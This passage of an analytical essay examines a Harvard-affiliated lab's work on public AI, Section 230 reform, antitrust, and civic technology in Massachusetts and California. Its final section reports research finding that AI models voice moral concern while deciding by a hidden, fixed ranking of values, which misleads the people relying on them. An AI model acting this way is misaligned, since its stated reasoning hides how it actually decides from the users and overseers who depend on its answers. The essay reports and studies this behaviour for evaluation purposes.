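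The historical examples for public AI are NASA's space research and ARPANET, the Defense Department network that led to the internet. Both show that public investment can produce valuable technology. But ARPANET is a poor example of lasting public control, because private companies took over the internet, and some of them became the platforms whose power the Lab now wants to reduce. A public AI programme that gave its results away could subsidize the same companies unless its terms of use prevented that.

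The most obvious objection to public AI is its cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital investment, while NASA's annual budget is about $25 billion. Much of the companies' spending has nothing to do with training models, but even a small fraction of it would exceed what a legislature is likely to spend on a public rival.

A supporter can reply that public AI doesn't need to match the most advanced models, and Switzerland has tested a version of that idea. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of language models. They trained it on a publicly funded supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which few companies have a commercial reason to support. They also published the training methods so outsiders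 can examine how the models were made. Apertus was well behind the best commercial systems when it was released.

For many public services that may not matter. An office that needs to put a housing letter into plain Spanish wants a reliable, cheap model that it can inspect. The reply is weaker for work that needs the most advanced abilities. A public model of moderate skill can't defend a hospital against an attacker who uses a much better one, and the government would learn little from owning it about what a new commercial system can do. It would also do little to lower the price of work that only the leading models can perform. So public AI could make governments less dependent on a few suppliers without much reducing the power that those suppliers get from having the best models.

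### Incentives, hype and cooperatives

The Lab examined the economic causes of that power at a conference on 8 May 2024, and several participants then wrote essays, which Pascal introduces in *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*. Ajeet Singh, a physician, writes about Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover to older and disabled Americans. He argues that for-profit companies in the programme use AI to collect more from patients and the government, and that in many cases this has prevented or worsened care.

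Singh's argument shows a limit of the Public AI proposal. An insurer that profits from refusing to cover treatment could deny claims with a public model as easily as with a private one. Public ownership would help only if the way the government pays the insurer also changed, or if patients got a quick way to appeal.

David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks argue that companies, investors and the media have presented generative AI as inevitable in order to hurry its adoption, and that choices made in the rush will constrain later ones even after the hype fades. Their expectation of a fading bubble looks wrong so far, because investment and the models' abilities have both grown a lot since 2024. Their point about lasting constraints doesn't depend on a bubble, since a school district that rewrites its lessons around one company's AI tutor will find it hard to switch, however good the tutor is.

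Sarah Hubbard proposes cooperatives, which their members own and control together. As Pascal summarizes her essay, they could operate at several layers of the stack, including cloud computing and data, and she appeals to a long American tradition of cooperative ownership. As part of that tradition, rural electricity cooperatives used federal loans to bring power to farms that private utilities had found unprofitable. A data cooperative could similarly let translators or radiologists bargain together over the use of their work, which would be more realistic than each of them negotiating with an AI company alone. Training a frontier model would be much harder for a cooperative, because members would have to raise billions of dollars without handing control to outside investors.

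### Section 230 and the algorithms behind social media

The Lab also works on AI that most people already use every day, the systems that choose what appears in a social media feed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects the companies that run these systems. Under Section 230, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user falsely writes that a dentist assaults patients, the dentist can sue the user but generally not the platform. The dentist could sue a newspaper that printed the same accusation in a reader's letter.

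The law came out of what R Street Institute's *Section 230* calls the moderator's dilemma. In the early 1990s, one American court treated an online service that did not screen posts like a bookshop, with little liability for what it carried, while another treated a service that screened posts as a publisher. A company could therefore protect itself by ignoring abuse. Section 230 removed that incentive, and it separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

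In *Policy 101: Section 230 Reform*, Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard argue that courts have stretched Section 230 to protect companies' own decisions about what to promote. They cite two lawsuits over terrorist content. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithms. *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) supports their argument less, because the Supreme Court found the underlying claim too weak and declined to decide the Section 230 question. The primer also recommends letting users take their data and social connections to another service. That would target the platforms' market power directly, since people often stay on a network they dislike because their friends are there.

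Stanger, Lanier and Tang made the fuller case in *Sunset and Renew* in October 2024. Jaron Lanier is a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They welcomed a bipartisan draft bill from May 2024 that would have set an expiry date for Section 230, but they thought repeal alone would not be enough and that Congress should pass a replacement at the same time. The replacement would keep protection for what people say themselves and remove it where a platform's algorithm amplifies a post to keep users engaged. In the dentist's case, the platform would still be protected for hosting the accusation, but not for recommending it to 100,000 strangers because angry posts hold attention.

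They compare this with financial law, which limits how money may circulate to prevent Ponzi schemes but does not ban investment. They also answer the writer Cory Doctorow, who objects that repeal would hurt small providers and non-profit sites such as Wikipedia. They have a good reply about Wikipedia, which is that it does not sell virality and that legislators can distinguish it from platforms that openly advertise their ability to optimize for engagement.

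It does much less to answer the main free-speech objection, which concerns the large platforms themselves. A company that faces lawsuits over what it recommends will tend to stop recommending anything that might provoke one. For example, a nurse might truthfully accuse a hospital of hiding deaths, and the hospital might threaten to sue. If the platform cannot check the facts and earns almost nothing from the post, it may stop showing it, so that hardly anyone hears the nurse even though she is still free to speak. The German Marshall Fund's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* accepts the case for rethinking liability but warns that changes could give governments or powerful platforms more control over speech.

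The Constitution creates a further difficulty. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, the kind Stanger, Lanier and Tang most want to reach. But feeds usually combine the two, for instance by removing hate speech and then ranking the remaining posts by predicted clicks, so courts would have to separate functions that engineers have built together.

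Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, has a narrower proposal to lift the liability shield for paid advertisements and for design features that are neither users' content nor the platform's own expression. Platforms already take payment for advertisements and can review them before they run, so liability for them would threaten ordinary speech less. This seems a safer first step than an expiry date, which could pass before Congress agreed on a replacement.

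### Allen on Europe and trust-busting

Allen takes the Lab's side on Section 230 in her 2026 interview with the European Center for Populism Studies. She told Gultasli that the law wrongly treats algorithms as speech, when they do the work of an editor and should carry an editor's liability. The comparison is fair about influence, but a newspaper editor can read every letter before printing it, and a platform handles far too many posts to do that.

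Allen sees this failure as part of a larger one, the United States' current inability to regulate technology companies. In her view liberal democracies can regulate them, as Europe has shown with its data protection law and the AI Act, and the American obstacle is political, so elections and reform can remove it. But Europe has begun to hesitate, which complicates her comparison. Third Way, an American think tank, reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has started a campaign to unwind EU laws on privacy and AI, amid slow growth and tariff pressure from Washington. This still fits Allen's view that the obstacle is political, but it suggests the problem isn't confined to America.

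The midterms are a better test of her claim that the people in power are "in bed with" technology companies. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that AI-focused political groups had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by the middle of 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to win races despite their spending. Wealthy interests evidently could not secure the election results they wanted with money, but they may have more success influencing officials already in office. Trump acted against state laws after Congress had refused to block them, which is more consistent with Allen's account.

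Her remedy for concentrated ownership is another era of trust-busting, like the one that broke up American industrial monopolies in the early twentieth century. Radsch (2026), in *Voters Handed Congress a Mandate to Confront Corporate Power and Technofascism*, likewise puts monopoly break-ups on the agenda for the new Congress. AI companies are hard to divide, though, because a language model split in half would not work, whereas the government could split Standard Oil into regional businesses that each had wells, refineries or customers. Antitrust law could more plausibly separate the businesses around the model, for example by making a cloud company sell its stake in a laboratory that rents computers from it.

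Courts may be a bigger obstacle than Congress. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found Google an illegal monopolist declined to make it sell Chrome, and in November another judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta. A new majority in Congress can do little about such rulings beyond holding hearings unless it rewrites the antitrust statutes.

### Federal power in a theory of shared power

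Most of these remedies would strengthen the federal government, which is in tension with the theory's opposition to rule by any single will. If the government ran a major public model and licensed its private competitors, a president could use the model to watch opponents and the licences to punish companies that refused to help. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 showed how completely one person can redirect agencies that depend on presidential orders.

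Allen compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which grew beyond Britain's control, and expects that nation-states can win such a struggle again. The British government did win, but when it took over the company's rule of India in 1858, Indians gained no more say than they had under the shareholders.

She addressed part of this when she told Gultasli that people now need a formal bill of rights against the powers of AI. It would spell out what existing protections, such as the one against searches without a warrant, require when a machine can monitor everyone cheaply. These rights would bind governments as well as companies. They would limit what officials may do with an AI system but give the public no say in what it is for.

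Dividing control would help with that. A state could run computing centres outside federal control, and a cooperative could own the data. Congress could put the regulator's duties in a statute, so that no president could cancel them alone, and keep the agency that issues licences separate from any agency that builds models. These choices fit Allen's theory better than one powerful federal body, though they would slow decisions and duplicate some spending. The Public AI primer leaves most of them open. It calls for "proper political oversight" but does not specify who could overrule the officials in charge of a public model.

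## Local government technology and a test of AI's moral judgement, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025 the Lab has also worked on local and state government, where its researchers think people experience democracy most directly. A town can change its budget website in a few weeks, while most of the Lab's federal proposals require Congress to act. This work concerns the digital civic infrastructure that the Roadmap had urged governments to fund. The Ash Center's *Digital Civic Infrastructure* page describes an overloaded system in which agencies receive more public comments than anyone can read and residents cannot find or understand the rules they live under. It leaves open whether new tools will give people more control or "further concentrate power".

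### Connect, learn, act

In October 2025 Sarah Hubbard and Cynthia Garcia, a research assistant at the Lab, classified these tools in the Ash Center's *A Framework for Digital Civic Infrastructure*, using three categories developed by the groups New_Public and Partners In Democracy. "Connect" tools help people find one another and local services. FindIt Cambridge, for example, lists events and programmes from nearly 500 organizations. "Learn" tools explain what is going on, as MetroBoston DataCommon does with 473 public datasets. "Act" tools let people take part in decisions. One of these, MAPLE, lets Massachusetts residents submit testimony on state bills and read other people's testimony, which the legislature has no legal duty to disclose.

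Hubbard and Garcia want a community to have tools of all three kinds, so that people with different skills and interests can take part. They want designers to aim for participation as well as efficiency. But they set no standard for deciding whether a tool has failed. Their example of a bad tool is Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website that crashed at its launch in 2013. Failure is harder to recognize when a website works perfectly but changes nothing. For example, MAPLE could collect 10,000 pieces of testimony that no legislator reads and still count as an "act" tool.

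The framework lacks a test that Allen's theory provides, which is whether people can influence the decision. It applies power-sharing to residents' chance to speak but does not specify who has to listen. The Lab says it publishes standards for evaluating such tools, but its Massachusetts study listed shared criteria as a task for future research in August 2026. The study's suggested criteria include how many residents use a tool, whether they are satisfied with it, and whether it raises trust in government.

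### Fifty-eight cities and towns

For *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts* (2026), Hubbard, Sun and colleagues examined 58 of the state's 351 municipalities. Between May and October 2025 they checked each one's website, social media, public meetings and local news. They also interviewed 32 municipal and state leaders.

By law, Massachusetts shares power unusually widely. In 260 towns, any voter can attend the town meeting and vote on the budget and local laws, but few do. The League of Women Voters looked at six towns and found that median attendance over twenty years was below 6 percent of registered voters in each. A 2020 study found that largely the same people keep coming, and that they are more likely than other residents to be older, white, homeowners or town employees.

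The websites do little to prepare anyone else. About 98 percent accept online payments, but more than 83 percent of the budgets are PDFs, which are typically long and hard to read. Nearly a quarter of the minutes are in files that can't be searched. More than 86 percent of the municipalities post recordings of their meetings online, but fewer than half let people speak at meetings from home.

A few companies supply most of the software. CivicPlus runs 85 percent of the websites and Granicus another 10 percent, while OpenGov supplies 57 percent of the permit and licence systems. Leaders complained that subscription costs were rising and that switching was expensive. In Shrewsbury, the information systems budget rose by $166,300 in a year, mainly because of software renewals. The Lab's Public AI primer calls for reducing this kind of dependence on suppliers, and at this scale towns can do something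 about it themselves. Eight municipalities north of Boston now share IT services through the town of Danvers, whose chief information officer estimates that each saves about 25 percent.

AI had made only a small difference by then. Three of the 58 websites had a chatbot. Some towns used AI to transcribe or translate meetings, and some managers used ChatGPT to summarize documents and draft emails. Hubbard and colleagues found the biggest gap in tools that help officials interpret and act on what residents tell them.

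The researchers did not choose these 58 places at random, so the figures are not estimates for the whole state. The interviewees were volunteers, who may care more about technology than their colleagues do. The researchers also recorded whether a tool existed, not how often people used it, so a remote meeting that nobody joins counts the same as a crowded one.

The study contains one hint of an effect. Of the 93 graduates of Arlington's Civic Academy, a six-week evening course on how the town works, including permits and public works, 31 report being active in local government. But people who choose to take such a course would probably have become involved anyway.

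### The Open Meeting Law

All 58 municipalities have a Facebook group that residents run, and many officials stay out of it for fear of breaking the state's Open Meeting Law. The law requires public bodies to announce meetings at least 48 hours ahead and forbids a quorum of members to deliberate outside them. If one member of a five-person board posts about closing a road, a second comments and a third clicks "like", they may have held an illegal meeting, because three members are a quorum, even though the whole town could read the exchange. The Lab's guide for municipal leaders, published on the Ash Center website, warns that tagging a colleague or liking their post can be enough to break the law.

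Woodland, Ramamurthy and Hubbard (2026) make 17 recommendations in *Massachusetts Open Meeting Law Policy Brief*. Under these, a member's post to the general public would count as deliberation only if fellow members replied, and a majority could read the same post without holding a "meeting". The Attorney General could excuse a member who had tried in good faith to comply. The changes are modest, and a board still could not decide on a road closure in a comment thread.

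Woodland and colleagues also ask legislators to explore a much broader change, under which only intentional violations would count as breaking the law. Lee (2026) reports in *Frustrations Surface at State Review of Open Meeting Law* that the state's Division of Open Government received 395 complaints for formal review in 2025 and found violations in 56 percent of those it reviewed. It identified six intentional violations, with fines totalling $1,350. Requiring intent could therefore excuse almost everything the division now corrects, including vague notices and incomplete minutes unrelated to social media. Residents at a June 2026 hearing already thought the penalties too weak.

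The other dispute is over remote access. The pandemic-era rules that let boards meet online expire in June 2027, according to Lee and the Lab's guide, though the policy brief gives 2028. The Lab supports the governor's Municipal Empowerment Act, which would make the permission permanent but let each board decide whether to use it. State Representative Antonio Cabral's rival bill would require every public body to offer both in-person and remote access. The Massachusetts Municipal Association objects that small towns lack the staff to fix a failed connection during an evening meeting.

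The Lab's position fits poorly with a theory of shared power, because a board that dislikes criticism could go back to meeting only in person and exclude the carers and disabled residents who had been joining from home. Woodland and colleagues want remote meetings to include public comment, but that would give a board another reason not to hold them. They also call for more state money for equipment, which would make Cabral's requirement practical for small towns and a better fit with Allen's principles.

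AI raises newer questions under the same law. Woodland and colleagues want the Attorney General to decide whether minutes drafted by AI are acceptable and how much human checking they need. Following a Californian proposal, they would also exclude AI systems from the public's right to take part in meetings. This would keep out a bot speaking on its own behalf, but a campaign group could still generate 5,000 letters and persuade 5,000 real people to sign them.

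### Open Book and Paraguay

When Austin Cyganiewicz was town manager of Rutland, departments began the annual budget by filling in a paper form and mailing it to his office. Commercial budget software cost too much for a small town, so he used AI tools to build a portal himself and published the code. Residents can see spending, a five-year forecast and comparisons with similar towns. He later built another for Sutton, called OpenBook Sutton. The Lab now promotes Open Book, a free budget tool that towns own and run themselves.

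The portals are a good example of AI helping a person do something that a small public body could not otherwise afford. There is little evidence that other towns are following. Carlisle and Tyngsborough each have a portal called *OpenBook*, and both portals have displayed the message "No towns published yet." They advertise a setup time of about ten minutes, but somebody has to upload new figures every year and answer residents' questions. ICMA, an association of local government managers, advises towns that free software still takes staff time and that a budget dashboard two years out of date is worse than none. Hubbard and colleagues describe the Rutland and Sutton portals but do not measure how many residents use them or whether they have led to any budget changes.

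David Riveros Garcia, a researcher at the Lab and a co-author of the Massachusetts study, doubts that publishing figures is enough. He built technology to fight corruption in Paraguay, and in a commentary that the Ash Center lists as *Transparency is Insufficient*, he argues from that experience that civic technology has to include power and collective action in its design. A parent who discovers online that a school repair fund is missing can do little alone, and a minister who controls the investigation can wait for the complaint to fade.

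Massachusetts towns are in a better position, because a voter who finds a strange item in the budget can challenge it at the town meeting and vote against it. Open Book would be most valuable there, because it would supplement power that residents already have. But attendance is below 6 percent, so someone would also have to get more residents to the meetings.

### From one comment to a decision

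In February 2026, the Lab released *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input*, which covers tools intended to connect what people say with what their governments do. California has tried this on a large scale with Engaged California, the country's first state-run deliberation programme, according to the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* page.

The programme's 2026 round is about how AI is affecting people's work. According to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*, anyone in the state can first comment online, and a smaller representative group then meets in live forums. For example, a warehouse worker might write that scheduling software cancels her shifts the night before, that nobody on site can overrule it, and that she wants a right of appeal to a human.

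She has to hear about the programme and find time for it, which already excludes many people in her position. The representative group can correct for that imbalance, but she probably won't be in it, so her point has to reach the group through a summary. Software can sort thousands of comments by meaning, and a language model can draft a summary of each set far faster than a team of officials could. But these tools can also file her comment under "job insecurity" and lose the part about appeals. Organizers can guard against this by linking every summary to the original comments and letting people see how the software classified theirs.

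Next, somebody turns the themes into proposals. If a right of appeal isn't among them, later discussion is unlikely to restore it. The forum may then favour ideas that everyone can accept, and it could choose a harmless training scheme over a right that employers resist. Finally, the recommendations go to officials, who may adopt only the cheap ones. Better software would reduce the losses in sorting and summarizing, but it cannot make an official give the worker her appeal.

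An earlier round, on recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires, completed this process. The Miami Herald reports that more than 900 people affected by the fires left over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options. It credits their plan with shaping decisions to bury power lines, set fire-resistant building standards and speed up permits. These are sensible measures that officials might well have chosen anyway. A measure that officials had opposed until residents asked for it would be better evidence of the plan's influence.

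AB 2103, the bill to make Engaged California permanent, places the programme in the state's Office of Data and Innovation so that it can survive a change of governor, according to the California Legislature's analysis. When the bill passed the Assembly, it did not define deliberation or specify any technology because the organizers wanted to keep improving the process, according to a notice on democracy.community. This flexibility could also let a less interested governor reduce the programme to an occasional survey.

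A column in the San Francisco Chronicle praises Engaged California for taking on bureaucracy and efficiency, and dismisses most citizens' assemblies as "feel-good exercises" far removed from real government. The Lab fellow Tyler Fisher offers an answer in the Ash Center's *City Charters Are Deliberative Democracy's Friends*, which proposes that cities write assemblies, participatory budgets and annual town meetings into their charters, which work like local constitutions, so that a new mayor cannot quietly drop them. His examples include Fort Collins, Colorado, where 20 residents deliberated over the future of 164 acres of land and 68 percent of the city's voters then approved their recommendations, giving them more force than a report to officials would have.

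### When a campaign costs almost nothing

People also have more reason to manipulate votes that have real consequences. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) considers the procedures that let citizens put a law on the ballot themselves. Its author, David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, has long regarded these procedures as "safety valves" because they let people act when their representatives ignore them. He expects AI to make the procedures cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law, organizing signature collection and tailoring arguments to each voter.

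He imagines a European country in 2029 where opaque networks finance a campaign for mass deportation. An AI model writes the measure and directs volunteers to likely supporters. Fictitious personas, including mothers and retired soldiers, argue for it online in perfect local dialect. The measure wins 58 percent of the vote and sets off a constitutional crisis, although every step followed the rules.

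A group used to have to recruit thousands of volunteers to get a proposal onto the ballot. Doing so showed that people cared about the proposal, and the group's members argued with a lot of strangers along the way. If software can get a proposal onto the ballot in days, the signatures still meet the legal threshold but are much weaker evidence that people care. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes, as the Lab does, that technology will make participation easier.

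Altman's evidence about the present is weaker than his reasoning about the future. He says only that a fake recording may have swayed Slovakia's close election in 2023, and he counts the 2016 Brexit vote as a similar case, though it came years before modern generative AI. He accepts a role for AI in politics but prefers "augmented deliberation", with watermarks on synthetic content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms. Allen and Weyl's objection to watermarks also applies to his proposal.

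Engaged California is fairly safe from a takeover like this, partly because officials choose the topic and can disregard the result. Fort Collins suggests a way to combine protection with influence, since a campaign trying to capture its process would have had to persuade residents who had studied the question together, and then the voters. Requiring a citizens' assembly to examine each ballot measure before the vote would restore some of the debate that cheap campaigning removes, though it would also slow the ballot process that serves as a safety valve.

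### "Crocodile Tears"

A model that summarizes public comments or advises a town manager has to treat some points as more important than others. Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu examined how models make such judgements in *Crocodile Tears: Can the Ethical-Moral Intelligence of AI Models Be Trusted?*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026. They studied how leading models respond to moral dilemmas and proposed a framework with four dimensions, which the Ash Center lists as moral expertise, sensitivity, coherence and transparency.

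These are different ways for an adviser to be good or bad. Someone can know a lot of moral philosophy and still fail to notice that a routine request will hurt somebody. Another person may always notice the harm but treat similar cases differently, or decide consistently but hide the real reason. A single score for "ethics" would combine these faults, although each needs a different remedy.

Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu found that the models imitate human moral concern while their decisions follow a hidden ranking of values. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether a kidney should go to a young woman or an older man who has waited longer. The model writes movingly about the unfairness of making him wait and then picks the woman. This looks like a hard choice, and the hospital cannot tell otherwise from one answer. But if the model picks the younger patient in fifty versions of the case, however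 long the older one has waited, then waiting time did not affect its choice, and the sympathetic paragraph misled the hospital about how the model decides.

Expressing concern for a value and then deciding against it can be honest, because somebody loses in a true dilemma and a good doctor would regret that too. The regret is misleading only if the value could never have changed the outcome. A fixed ranking of values treats similar cases alike, so the same ranking might lead a model to do well on coherence and badly on transparency. The remedy is to disclose the ranking and let people dispute it, since otherwise a company's training choices settle a moral question for everyone who uses the model.

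A model's answers to dilemmas do not establish how it would behave in the middle of a long task, when nobody has labelled the problem as a moral one. They also do not show whether a ranking came from the training text, the people who rated the model's answers or the company's instructions. A ranking found in one version of a model may not hold in the next. A town that wants AI to summarize objections to a homeless shelter would have to test the version it is about to use, with comments from its own residents, and check whether the fears of homeowners regularly displace the needs of the people who would sleep there.
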